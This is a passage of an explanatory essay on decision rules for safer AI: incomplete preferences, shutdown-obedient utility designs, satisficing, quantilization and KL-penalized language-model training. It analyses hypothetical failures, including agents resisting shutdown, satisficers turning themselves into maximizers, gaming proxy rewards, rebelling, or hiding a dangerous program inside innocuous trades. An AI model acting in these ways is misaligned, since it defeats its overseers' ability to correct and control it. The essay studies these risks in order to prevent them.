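Requiring agreement also has odd results. If she can also choose the small town, which has utility 6 in both columns, she has no preference between the town and the mountains, or between the town and the city. But a coin toss between the mountains and the city has an expected utility of 5 in both columns, so she prefers the town to the coin toss, even though she doesn't prefer it to either possible outcome. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set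 of options, a principle that forbids this pattern conflicts with the independence axiom.

### Impossibility theorems in ethics

Similar trouble arises when a machine's decisions affect whole populations. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses several theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them, roughly, starts with a population of extremely happy people. Making each of them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't seem to make things worse. Suppose this population is then replaced with an equally large one in which everyone is equally well off, just above the level of the added people. If enough people were added, the gain in equality seems to make this at least as good. Making everyone slightly happier after that is clearly better, though their lives are still barely worth living.

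But it also seems that the extremely happy population is at least as good as any number of people with lives barely worth living. The four judgments form a cycle, so no utility function can fit them all. Eckersley argues that learning values from people does not help, because human supervisors who compare populations two at a time will make the same incompatible judgments.

Many philosophers respond by giving up one of the judgments. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one of these answers into a machine while people disagree so much. He proposes making the objective uncertain, and proves how much uncertainty is required. If the machine leaves some comparisons open, it must leave at least two open, since any three of the judgments settle the fourth comparison by transitivity. If it instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, the four judgments' probabilities of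 being violated add up to at least 1, because every ranking violates at least one judgment. At least one judgment therefore has a probability of 1/4 or more of being violated.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. This conjecture is too optimistic about an agent that averages over utility functions and expects to learn nothing more, because such an agent behaves as if its objective were fixed. It is more plausible for another rule he suggests, under which the agent acts only if one action's probability of being best exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision.

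In *The Specification Trap*, first posted in December 2025, Austin Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there is no correct weighting of these values for a machine to discover, and the "true utility function" it tries to estimate in an assistance game doesn't exist. Spizzirri adds that assuming one exists is itself a value judgment, which no amount of data about behavior can justify.

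Spizzirri doesn't think leaving options unranked solves the problem, because when a machine has to act, it must still apply some implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. He adds that asking every time isn't practical at scale. But people facing hard choices have much the same alternatives, so this difficulty isn't specific to assistance games. His objection to the "true utility function" is more damaging, because Russell's machine can't represent the possibility that a person doesn't have one.

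### An assistance game without complete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues try to give the robot a way to represent preferences that may not fit one utility function. They begin with their version of the off-switch game, in which the robot learns a single utility function from a person's stated preferences. It does this by fitting a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to those preferences. This gives the robot an estimate of each action's utility and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

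Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty led to similar decisions to one another, although they differed in accuracy and in the amount of computation they needed. In response to Neth's worry that exact Bayesian updating is intractable, Benavoli and colleagues use this result to argue that a rough representation of uncertainty is better than none.

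They then give the person two utility functions and force her to choose. She combines the functions using a weight that varies slightly each time. Suppose the traveler's weight on hiking averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. She picks the mountains over the city whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is about 84 percent of the time. But she always picks the mountains with breakfast over the mountains without it. Some of her choices between the mountains and the city look like mistakes to a robot that assumes she has one utility function, even though she is fully rational. If the robot represents no uncertainty, it won't defer to her.

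Developers often collect training data for language models by having people choose the better of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues would also let people say they can't compare the answers. The robot would then learn several utility functions for one person and compare actions on each. Their earlier results still hold when one action is better on every function. Otherwise, the robot remains undecided and takes no action.

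Doing nothing is a good default for a booking agent but a bad one for a car approaching an obstacle. The guarantee is also weaker than before. If the person is rational, acting is never better than deferring on every function, but deferring isn't always better than acting. Suppose the traveler already has a city booking and the robot is considering the mountains. If it defers, she keeps the city, since the mountains aren't better on both functions. If it acts, she gets the mountains, which she doesn't consider worse. Her preferences don't require the robot to leave the booking alone, so the designers have to add a rule that it does nothing when undecided.

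### Putting shutdown first

For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues describe each outcome by whether the robot is on or off, $a$, and what happens to its task, $x$. They want the robot to obey orders to shut down and orders to stay on, without its preferences about tasks depending on its preferences about shutdown, or the reverse. This independence means that the utility is a sum:

$$\nu([a,x])=\nu_1(a)+\nu_2(x)$$

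If $\nu_1$ doesn't depend on what the person ordered, the robot can't always obey. To obey every order to shut down, it must value being off more than being on, by a margin larger than anything at stake in its task. To obey every order to stay on, it needs the opposite preference. So $\nu_1$ has to depend on the order and include a bonus for obeying it.

The bonus also has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 15 is enough for one task, but a robot with two tasks left could gain 20 by staying on. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because a task worth 3 and a task worth 8 would both total infinity, and the robot could not choose between them.

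Benavoli and colleagues therefore drop continuity, also called the Archimedean property, and allow one good to matter so much that no amount of another outweighs it. Their robot ranks outcomes lexicographically, comparing them on obedience first and considering the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can outweigh an order to shut down, but the robot can still choose the best way to do its task while obeying. They recommend building this ranking in, because a robot that learned it from data that omitted the person's orders could acquire a general preference for being on or off, depending on which was more common in the data.

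Lexicographic rankings work badly when probabilities are small. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot whose highest priority was never to kill might refuse to drive at all, but they argue that an order to shut down is much clearer. That helps only if the robot is certain which actions obey the order. Suppose instead that its actions affect the chance that it will receive or carry out such an order. If it compares expected values on obedience first, it will give up any amount of useful work to lower the risk of failure from one in a million to one in two million. It might spend all its time testing its switch. Bales's example of the penny follows the same pattern.

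### Can a prior represent disagreement?

A defender of Russell's design can reply that a prior already represents disagreement. An agent that gives the hiker's and the museum-goer's utility functions equal probability takes both into account, whether they belong to two people or to one person torn between them.

For a single choice, this reply works fairly well. If one option is better than another on both functions, it has the higher average, so the agent never picks an option when the traveler would prefer another one on the list. When it books the mountains with breakfast, it settles something she had left open without going against any of her preferences. Its choice does depend on how the designers scaled the two functions.

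The reply is less convincing about learning and deference. The agent expects her choices to reveal which utility function is right. If it allows for mistakes and sees her pick the mountains 84 percent of the time, it may conclude that the mountains are slightly better for her and that she errs the rest of the time. The second off-switch theorem implies that a robot that is confident in its estimate and considers her unreliable has little reason to ask her. Wang argues that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they form a preference they didn't have before. An agent that assumes the preference already exists has no reason to give her time to form it.

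A better reply is to broaden the prior so that each candidate $\theta$ is a set of utility functions, with a single function as a special case. Benavoli and colleagues make a similar point when they tell critics that ordinary Bayesian methods can learn incomplete preferences. The answer "neither" then becomes useful evidence. But if the agent concludes that the traveler has two utility functions, maximizing expected utility no longer determines what it should do, because there is no single utility to take the expectation of. The designers must either choose weights for her functions or add a rule for options she can't rank, such as asking her or waiting. With such a rule, the agent can still be uncertain about her preferences and learn from her, but it is no longer simply an expected utility maximizer.

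## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches its threshold, so it can have a complete utility function without maximizing it. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't carry out the calculations that maximizing expected utility requires.

### From Simon to safety

In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Byron describes two simplifications that Simon made. The agent rates each outcome as satisfactory or unsatisfactory instead of giving it a number. It then picks an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, so it doesn't need probabilities. Byron imagines a bettor who would be satisfied with winning more than $100, or with losing a $10 stake after a chance at such a win. Not betting is unsatisfactory, and so is backing a horse that pays only $50. The bettor therefore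 backs a long shot that pays $250, without working out how likely it is to win.

An agent can also use the rule to decide when to stop searching. Someone choosing a wine for dinner can take the first one that is good enough.

Defenders of maximizing reply that people who settle for less are often maximizing after all, if you count the time and effort they save. The philosopher Michael Slote thinks settling can be rational even when it saves neither. If you have a Zinfandel and a Shiraz and prefer the Zinfandel, he thinks you can still rationally open the Shiraz, provided it is good enough.

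A safety proposal needs something closer to Slote's version of satisficing than to Simon's. Simon justified satisficing by the limits on what an agent can calculate, and those limits matter less as machines get better at calculating. Designers who worry about Goodhart's law want an agent that stops at good enough even when it could easily find an option with a higher score.

### Three rules with one name

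Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, $N$, and its target is 9. In an example from Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), such an agent is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. But people use "satisficer" for at least three different rules:

- Accept any action with $\mathbb{E}[N]\ge 9$.
- Maximize $\Pr(N\ge 9)$, the probability of reaching the target.
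- Maximize $\mathbb{E}[\min(N,9)]$, the expected value of a utility function capped at the target.

The table compares four plans, each of which produces either the stated number of paperclips or none:

| Plan | $\mathbb{E}[N]$ | $\Pr(N\ge 9)$ | $\mathbb{E}[\min(N,9)]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten on a machine that works 90% of the time | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Make ten, with a backup machine, for 99% reliability | 9.9 | 0.99 | 8.91 |
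| Make ten, with a country's factories as backup, for 99.9999% reliability | 9.99999 | 0.999999 | 8.999991 |
| Take a one-in-a-million chance of ten million | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |

The first rule accepts all four plans. The other two choose the third plan, because both are still maximizers. Taking over the factories adds less than 0.1 to the capped utility, but the utility function has no penalty for using them, so any gain is enough. The agent will prefer a larger takeover if it would make success even more certain. Designers could subtract a penalty for using resources, but they would have to set one for everything the agent might use.

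The second and third rules can also lead to different choices. Offered either eight paperclips for certain or an even chance of nine, an agent following the second rule gambles, while one following the third takes the eight.

A cap does make an agent turn down long shots like the fourth plan. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes using this to deter rebellion, by training AI systems toward a utility function of wealth that levels off, $u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01, with wealth in dollars, and an AI gives itself a 50 percent chance of seizing vast wealth by rebelling. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it prefer cooperating. Forethought concedes that an AI nearly certain of success would still rebel. With a much larger $\alpha$, the AI would, like the paperclip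 maker, care mostly about being sure, and would rather take a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 than a 51 percent chance of being paid $394.

Limiting a reward does not guarantee that a trained agent will stop pursuing it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated world. The agents also earned reward for relieving "needs" that built up over time, up to a limit of 0.75 per attempt. When they were given an action that reset the needs, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In the layouts Metoyer checked, the best policy would still have reached the goal, using at most two resets, so the failure came from the learning algorithm and not from what the reward favored. In a further test, agents that lost 0.1 reward per reset learned the task in every run.

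### Armstrong's two objections

Armstrong first objects to the rule that accepts any action with high enough expected utility. An agent that always takes the best action can expect at least as much utility as one that sometimes settles for less. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer that carries out the plan. This may be easier for a system that can rewrite its own code.

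A commenter supplied a case in which the satisficer has to turn itself into a maximizer to reach its target. Sally is on a game show and wants an expected total of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and then, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, which raises her expected total to 9.

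Sally could instead commit to a strategy before the toss. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer able to do this would behave like a maximizer anyway. That is true of Sally, since only the best strategy reaches her target. But another commenter pointed out that when several strategies reach the target, the agent can still choose among them by its original rule. If Sally's utility is capped at 9, she has no reason to rewrite herself, because 9 and 10 are worth the same to her. Armstrong replied that she would then already be a maximizer.

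The title of Armstrong's post overstates his argument. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, but it may still become one. This is not very reassuring, because designers choose satisficing to rule such actions out. Even a satisficer that can't change its own code could build a separate machine to gather resources, and that machine might keep gathering them after the satisficer had what it needed. Turner has since extended his work on power-seeking to satisficers.

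One could require the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold after reaching it. Armstrong replied that the agent might blind itself or switch itself off at that point, so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

He later decided that the more serious problem was that a satisficer's behavior is undefined. Suppose an agent can meet its threshold by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and stop, or it could first send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans meet the threshold, and the rule doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. Armstrong's point is that a satisficer won't necessarily do the minimum, as people imagine, unless its designers define "minimum" and build it in.

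Simon's stopping rule partly fills this gap, since the agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds. The agent's safety then depends on the order in which it considers plans and on whether any plan can reach the threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a satisficer that learns by trial and error which options pay well, and finds that it never settles on an option if the threshold is too high. Another suggestion is for the agent to reach the threshold as quickly as possible, but it would then be maximizing speed. Quantilization instead chooses at random.

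### Passing a target down from step to step

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that tries to specify how an agent should choose without a utility function. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* explains that the project takes this approach because there may be no objective that an advanced AI could safely maximize. SatisfIA's agents instead receive an "aspiration," a constraint on what they should bring about.

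In the simplest version, the aspiration is a single target for the expected total of some quantity. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* uses the example of a household robot that buys apples. More apples are not better, and the robot should bring back 2.5 on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that arrives before closing time two-thirds of the time. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three. It proceeds as follows:

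1. It works out the lowest and highest expected totals that each action allows. These are 0 for staying at home, 3 to 6 for walking, and 2 to 4 for the bus.
2. It gives each action its own target, the number in that action's range closest to the current target. The targets are 0, 3 and 2.5.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower, and randomizes between them so that the average is right.
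4. After acting, it looks at what is now possible and sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range.

If the robot chooses between staying and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack. If it chooses between staying and taking the bus, it always takes the bus, because the target for the bus is already 2.5. This target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market two-thirds of the time, it brings home 2.5 apples on average.

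The method provably achieves any feasible target if the agent's model of the world is correct. But an agent can reach the right average in an unsafe way. For example, one with a target for the global temperature could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Choosing intermediate actions is meant to avoid this, although the robot that walks to the market still has to buy the minimum when it gets there.

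*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities and a set of acceptable totals. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At each step, the agent shifts and shrinks the set of acceptable totals so that the set always remains within reach. It never combines the quantities into a single score.

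Many plans usually satisfy such a constraint, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to address the problem of undefined behavior. For instance, the agent can favor actions that resemble a default policy, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against minimizing these risk measures outright, since that would be another form of optimization. Instead, they suggest only making the agent more likely to choose the safer actions.

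Such criteria are hard to write. In another exercise from the project, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can gather at most six a day. Two criteria based only on the next step led to uneven harvests. The first, intended to keep the agent's targets moderate, made it gather six apples on each of the first two days. The second, intended to keep its daily harvests moderate, made it do nothing for four days and then rush.

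The guarantees assume that the agent knows the probability of each action's possible outcomes, in a finite world where no state recurs. Dima and colleagues' experiments tested how much computation part of the method needs, so they provide no evidence about whether the criteria make agents safer. The project also leaves open Armstrong's first objection, that an agent that doesn't maximize could still cause other agents to maximize. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* places that question outside the project's scope.

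Heitzig's latest work moves back toward maximizing. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the robot a measure of people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of eight goals has three bits of power. The robot combines this measure across people and over time, giving more weight to those with little power, and chooses action $a$ with probability

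$$\pi(a)\propto 2^{\beta Q(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is its score in bits. With $\beta=1$, an action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely. As $\beta$ grows, the robot approaches a full maximizer. Heitzig and Potham avoid going that far because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximization could drive those to undesirable extremes.

The robot doesn't try to learn what people want, so the design doesn't depend on people having a true utility function. But the robot still needs a model of how people would act if they had each possible goal, much like the model an assistance game requires.

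Heitzig and Potham's results come from small mathematical examples. In one, where people give the wrong order 10 percent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once before it obeys. In another, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, also uses a gridworld experiment. In both versions, Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people.

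### The proxy utility stays the same

A threshold limits how far an agent optimizes its proxy utility, but doesn't correct errors in that proxy. In the railway example, the agent's function rates the crash at 1.0 and the other three outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 accepts three of these outcomes, including the crash. If it chooses among them at random, it crashes the trains a third of the time.

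An agent told to aim for between 0.6 and 0.95 would rule out the crash, which is a good argument for a target range over a minimum. But this works only because the error made the crash look better than everything else. If the function had given the crash 0.8, the agent would have accepted it.

Things the proxy leaves out fare better under satisficing, though by luck. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, an agent that needs only 3 units of happiness leaves enough resources for more than 3 units of beauty, but its rule also allows it to use those resources.

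Satisficing can also remove an uncertain agent's reason to ask what people want. The holiday-booking agent asked its question because the answer would raise its expected utility from 6 to 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 could book any of the three destinations without asking, since each has an expected utility of at least 5.

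## Quantilization: sampling from the better ordinary actions

A satisficer's rule often doesn't determine which of many acceptable plans the agent will carry out, and some of those plans may be disastrous. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses among good plans at random but is unlikely to choose unusual ones. It relies on a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that the designers trust, such as the distribution of actions a person might take in the same position. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

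### The rule

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution, and let $q$ be a fraction between 0 and 1. A $q$-quantilizer works as follows:

1. It ranks the actions that the base distribution could produce by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top until the base probabilities add up to $q$. If the last action would take the total past $q$, it counts only the part that fits.
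3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it counted.

An action that falls wholly within the top fraction therefore has probability $\gamma(a)/q$, and an action below the cut-off has probability 0. With $q=1$, the agent samples from the base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, the agent approaches a maximizer that considers only actions the base distribution could produce.

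An agent can approximate the rule by sampling. To act as a 0.1-quantilizer, it could draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, rank them, and carry out one of the best 100 at random. This takes a lot of computation when $q$ is very small, since an agent choosing from the top billionth has to draw billions of plans or search for the best ones some other way.

Taylor's motivating example was an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose the base distribution describes what human investors do, with these invented numbers:

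| Plan | Base probability | Expected profit ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money in cash | 30% | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 50% | 5 |
| Research companies and buy the undervalued ones | 19.99% | 8 |
| Crash the market and profit from the fall | 0.01% | 100 |

A 0.1-quantilizer needs 10 percent of the base probability. The crash supplies 0.01 percent and research the other 9.99, so the agent researches companies 99.9 percent of the time and crashes the market 0.1 percent of the time. If a crash does a million dollars' worth of harm that the utility function leaves out, agents with different values of $q$ can expect these results, in thousands of dollars:

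| Agent | Chance of a crash | Profit | Hidden harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator ($q=1$) | 0.01% | 4.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 0.1% | 8.1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | 1% | 8.9 | 10 | −1.1 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

### The bound on hidden costs

In the table, the expected harm rises tenfold each time $q$ falls to a tenth. It can never rise faster than that, whatever the harm is. Let $c(a)$ be a cost that the utility function leaves out. It can be any function of the action, as long as it is never negative. Since no action has a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$,

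$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

where $Q_q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer picks $a$. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The trading agent reaches this limit because the harmful plan is also the one its utility function ranks highest. If the harm came from keeping cash, the quantilizer would avoid it altogether.

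Designers need only a limit on the average harm under the base distribution, and don't have to know which actions are harmful or why. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, sets $q$ to that limit divided by the expected harm the designers will accept. If human investors do $100 of harm on average and the designers will accept $1,000, then $q$ should be 0.1.

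The same survey warns that $q$ is tempting to lower, because lowering it seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. An investor who saw only the profits in the table would be pleased to lower $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01, even though this would turn the true result from a gain into a loss.

### A maximizer with a limit on each action

No other rule earns more expected utility under the same guarantee. To see this, suppose the designers demand that, for *every* non-negative cost function, the agent's expected cost be at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. Consider a cost function that charges $1/\gamma(a^*)$ for one action $a^*$ and nothing for any other. Its expected value under the base distribution is 1. If the agent takes $a^*$ with probability $P(a^*)$, its expected cost is $P(a^*)/\gamma(a^*)$, so the demand implies

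$$P(a^*)\le\frac{\gamma(a^*)}{q}$$

This argument works for any action the base distribution could produce, and an action it could never produce must have probability 0. So every action has a maximum probability. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility possible within these limits by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

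A quantilizer is therefore an expected utility maximizer under a constraint. It maximizes expected proxy utility by choosing a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. Because the constraint must hold for every possible hidden cost, one can also read it as a way to prepare for the worst possible error in the objective.

The agent has to choose at random, rather than settle on the one action that best combines high utility with being fairly normal. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when there is a continuum of actions, any agent that settles on a single one can suffer unlimited hidden losses. The trading example shows the problem on a small scale. Suppose the agent maximizes $U(a)+10\ln\gamma(a)$, which penalizes unusual plans. It still crashes the market every time, because the crash scores 7.9 and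 the runner-up, the index fund, scores −1.9.

### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer

Armstrong's objection to satisficers is that they can reach their threshold by turning themselves into maximizers or building one. MIRI replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. However much utility a maximizer would produce, a quantilizer can't raise the probability of building one by more than a factor of $1/q$. If people in the agent's position would build one one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000.

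A quantilizer could likewise choose Armstrong's cream-cheese plan, but it hardly ever would, because people rarely do such things.

However, the strength of this reply depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds other agents. If the base distribution describes software engineers, who write optimization programs all the time, then building a maximizer may be an ordinary action and the bound may not help much. The bound also covers only the probability of building a maximizer, and nothing limits what the maximizer does once it exists.

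### Where the base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* asks where designers could get a trustworthy distribution of actions, and how they would estimate the average harm those actions cause. Human behavior is the obvious source, but it includes fraud and sabotage, which a quantilizer may make up to $1/q$ times as common if they score well.

A base distribution that treats all plans alike would be much worse. If it picks each bit of a program at random, any particular 30-bit program has a probability of about one in a billion. A quantilizer with a smaller $q$ than that would be certain to run such a program if it scored highest, so it would offer no protection against a short, dangerous program. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends results about power-seeking to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

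Even a good base distribution can't make up for a bad enough proxy. If every plan that scores well does serious harm, a low $q$ selects harmful plans and a high $q$ yields mediocre ones. Quantilization works best when people sometimes do much better than average by ordinary means, as some investors do by researching companies.

### Many small choices

So far, the agent has made only one choice. MIRI reports Taylor's result that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a small example shows why.

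An agent plays two independent games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, and $q$ is one eighth. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both its numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. So if pairs in that range cause some hidden harm and other pairs cause none, the agent's expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution.

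The agent could instead treat the two games as one decision and sample from the best eighth of all *pairs*, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. All the costly pairs are in this group, but each is only 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected cost is also only 8 times as high. The agent's expected total falls from 1.875 to about 1.67, which is still more than the 1 that imitation would yield.

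The gap widens with every further choice. After ten games, separate quantilizing can multiply the expected cost by $8^{10}$, more than a billion. If the costs of the choices add up, the factor stays at 8 however many games there are, and there is an efficient algorithm for quantilizing a whole policy in a Markov decision process. But the harm can come from the combination of choices. An agent might buy or sell one share every minute, each with probability one half under the base distribution, while another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0. After a million minutes, the computer runs the record as a program. The agent could write any program of that length, including a dangerous AI, without making any single trade more than twice as likely as usual.

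An agent can avoid the problem by quantilizing over complete plans, as in the joint version of the two games. It then has to evaluate everything it will ever do as one action, and is limited to a single factor of $1/q$ for all of it.

### When ordinary actions have large hidden stakes

The cost bound is also weak when ordinary behavior has large hidden costs. For example, the time at which someone leaves home may affect who meets whom and, through a long chain of events, cause or prevent a war. The expected harm of such an action could be enormous but cancelled by an equally large expected benefit. A quantilizer may multiply the harm by up to $1/q$ without preserving the benefit that cancelled it.

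Carey works out how much this matters. He writes the true reward as the proxy $U$ plus a hidden part $I$, and assumes that people's demonstrations have an average hidden reward of at least $-k$. If the hidden reward of an action never exceeds $c$, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

Suppose $k=1$ and $q=0.1$. If the hidden reward is never positive, so that $c=0$, the agent loses at most 10 to hidden costs. If the hidden reward can be as high as 5, so that $c=5$, the agent can lose 55. People's average hidden reward of −1 might come from +5 on nine tenths of their actions and −55 on the remaining tenth, which might be the tenth the proxy ranks highest.

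If the hidden reward has no upper limit, quantilizing loses its guarantee, and only exact imitation of the base distribution keeps one. Any other agent takes some actions more often than the base distribution does and others less often. The first group could be arbitrarily harmful, and the second beneficial enough to offset that harm. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, quantilizing still isn't the best choice, because imitating or maximizing offers a better guarantee.

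These are worst cases. If the proxy is unrelated to an action's remote effects, those effects still average out when the agent selects for the proxy. But a designer who relies on the theorem needs a task in which people's ordinary actions have no large hidden benefits. This is plausible for an agent that sorts mail, but much less plausible for one that runs a company for ten years.

### Carey's experiments

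Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and earns points.

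People supplied 901 demonstrations of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. An imitator learned from all of them, while the quantilizers learned only from the fraction $q$ with the highest proxy reward, for values of $q$ from one half down to one hundredth. A third kind of agent used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

The proxy maximizers failed as expected. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, and only with $q=0.01$. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse.

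Hopper was a favorable case because leaning forward went along with good performance in the human demonstrations and only failed beyond them. Video Pinball should have been favorable too, because it was the only one of the three tasks in which the hidden reward was never positive and the theorem applied. The disappointing result may be due to a lack of data, since the top hundredth of 380 games is about four games. Carey mentions a related problem, that his quantilizers only approximated the distribution the theorem describes.

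The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad proxy, but give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation. They are also small by present standards.

### The reference-model penalty in language models

Developers of language models use a close relative of quantilization. They train a model to earn a high score from a reward model, which predicts what people will like, and penalize it for straying from a reference model, usually a copy from before this training. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

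$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\gamma)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution over outputs and $\gamma$ the reference model's. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\lambda$ times this divergence:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\gamma(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

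where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the penalty is equivalent to setting a limit on the divergence, so this agent too is a maximizer under a constraint.

Both agents start from $\gamma$ and make high-scoring actions more likely. The quantilizer multiplies an action's probability by at most $1/q$, however high the score. The penalized agent's factor grows exponentially with the score and has no fixed limit. In the trading example with $\lambda=20$, the penalized agent crashes the market 1.2 percent of the time, 118 times as often as people do, and its expected profit is $5,600. The 0.1-quantilizer has a higher expected profit and crashes the market a twelfth as often. KL divergence can be small even when a rare disaster becomes much more likely. The penalized agent's divergence is only 0.055, compared with about 1.6 for the quantilizer.

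*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous overestimates are not too rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence from the reference model close to zero, without being any more useful than that model. It only has to produce the overrated outputs slightly more often. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit.

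Kwa and colleagues' results also cover what is effectively a quantilizer, an agent that samples from the reference distribution among outputs scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of true utility, the agent's expected true utility falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. So Goodhart's law can cancel the benefit of quantilizing, even where it doesn't make the agent worse than imitation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, but they think real errors are probably not independent of true utility.

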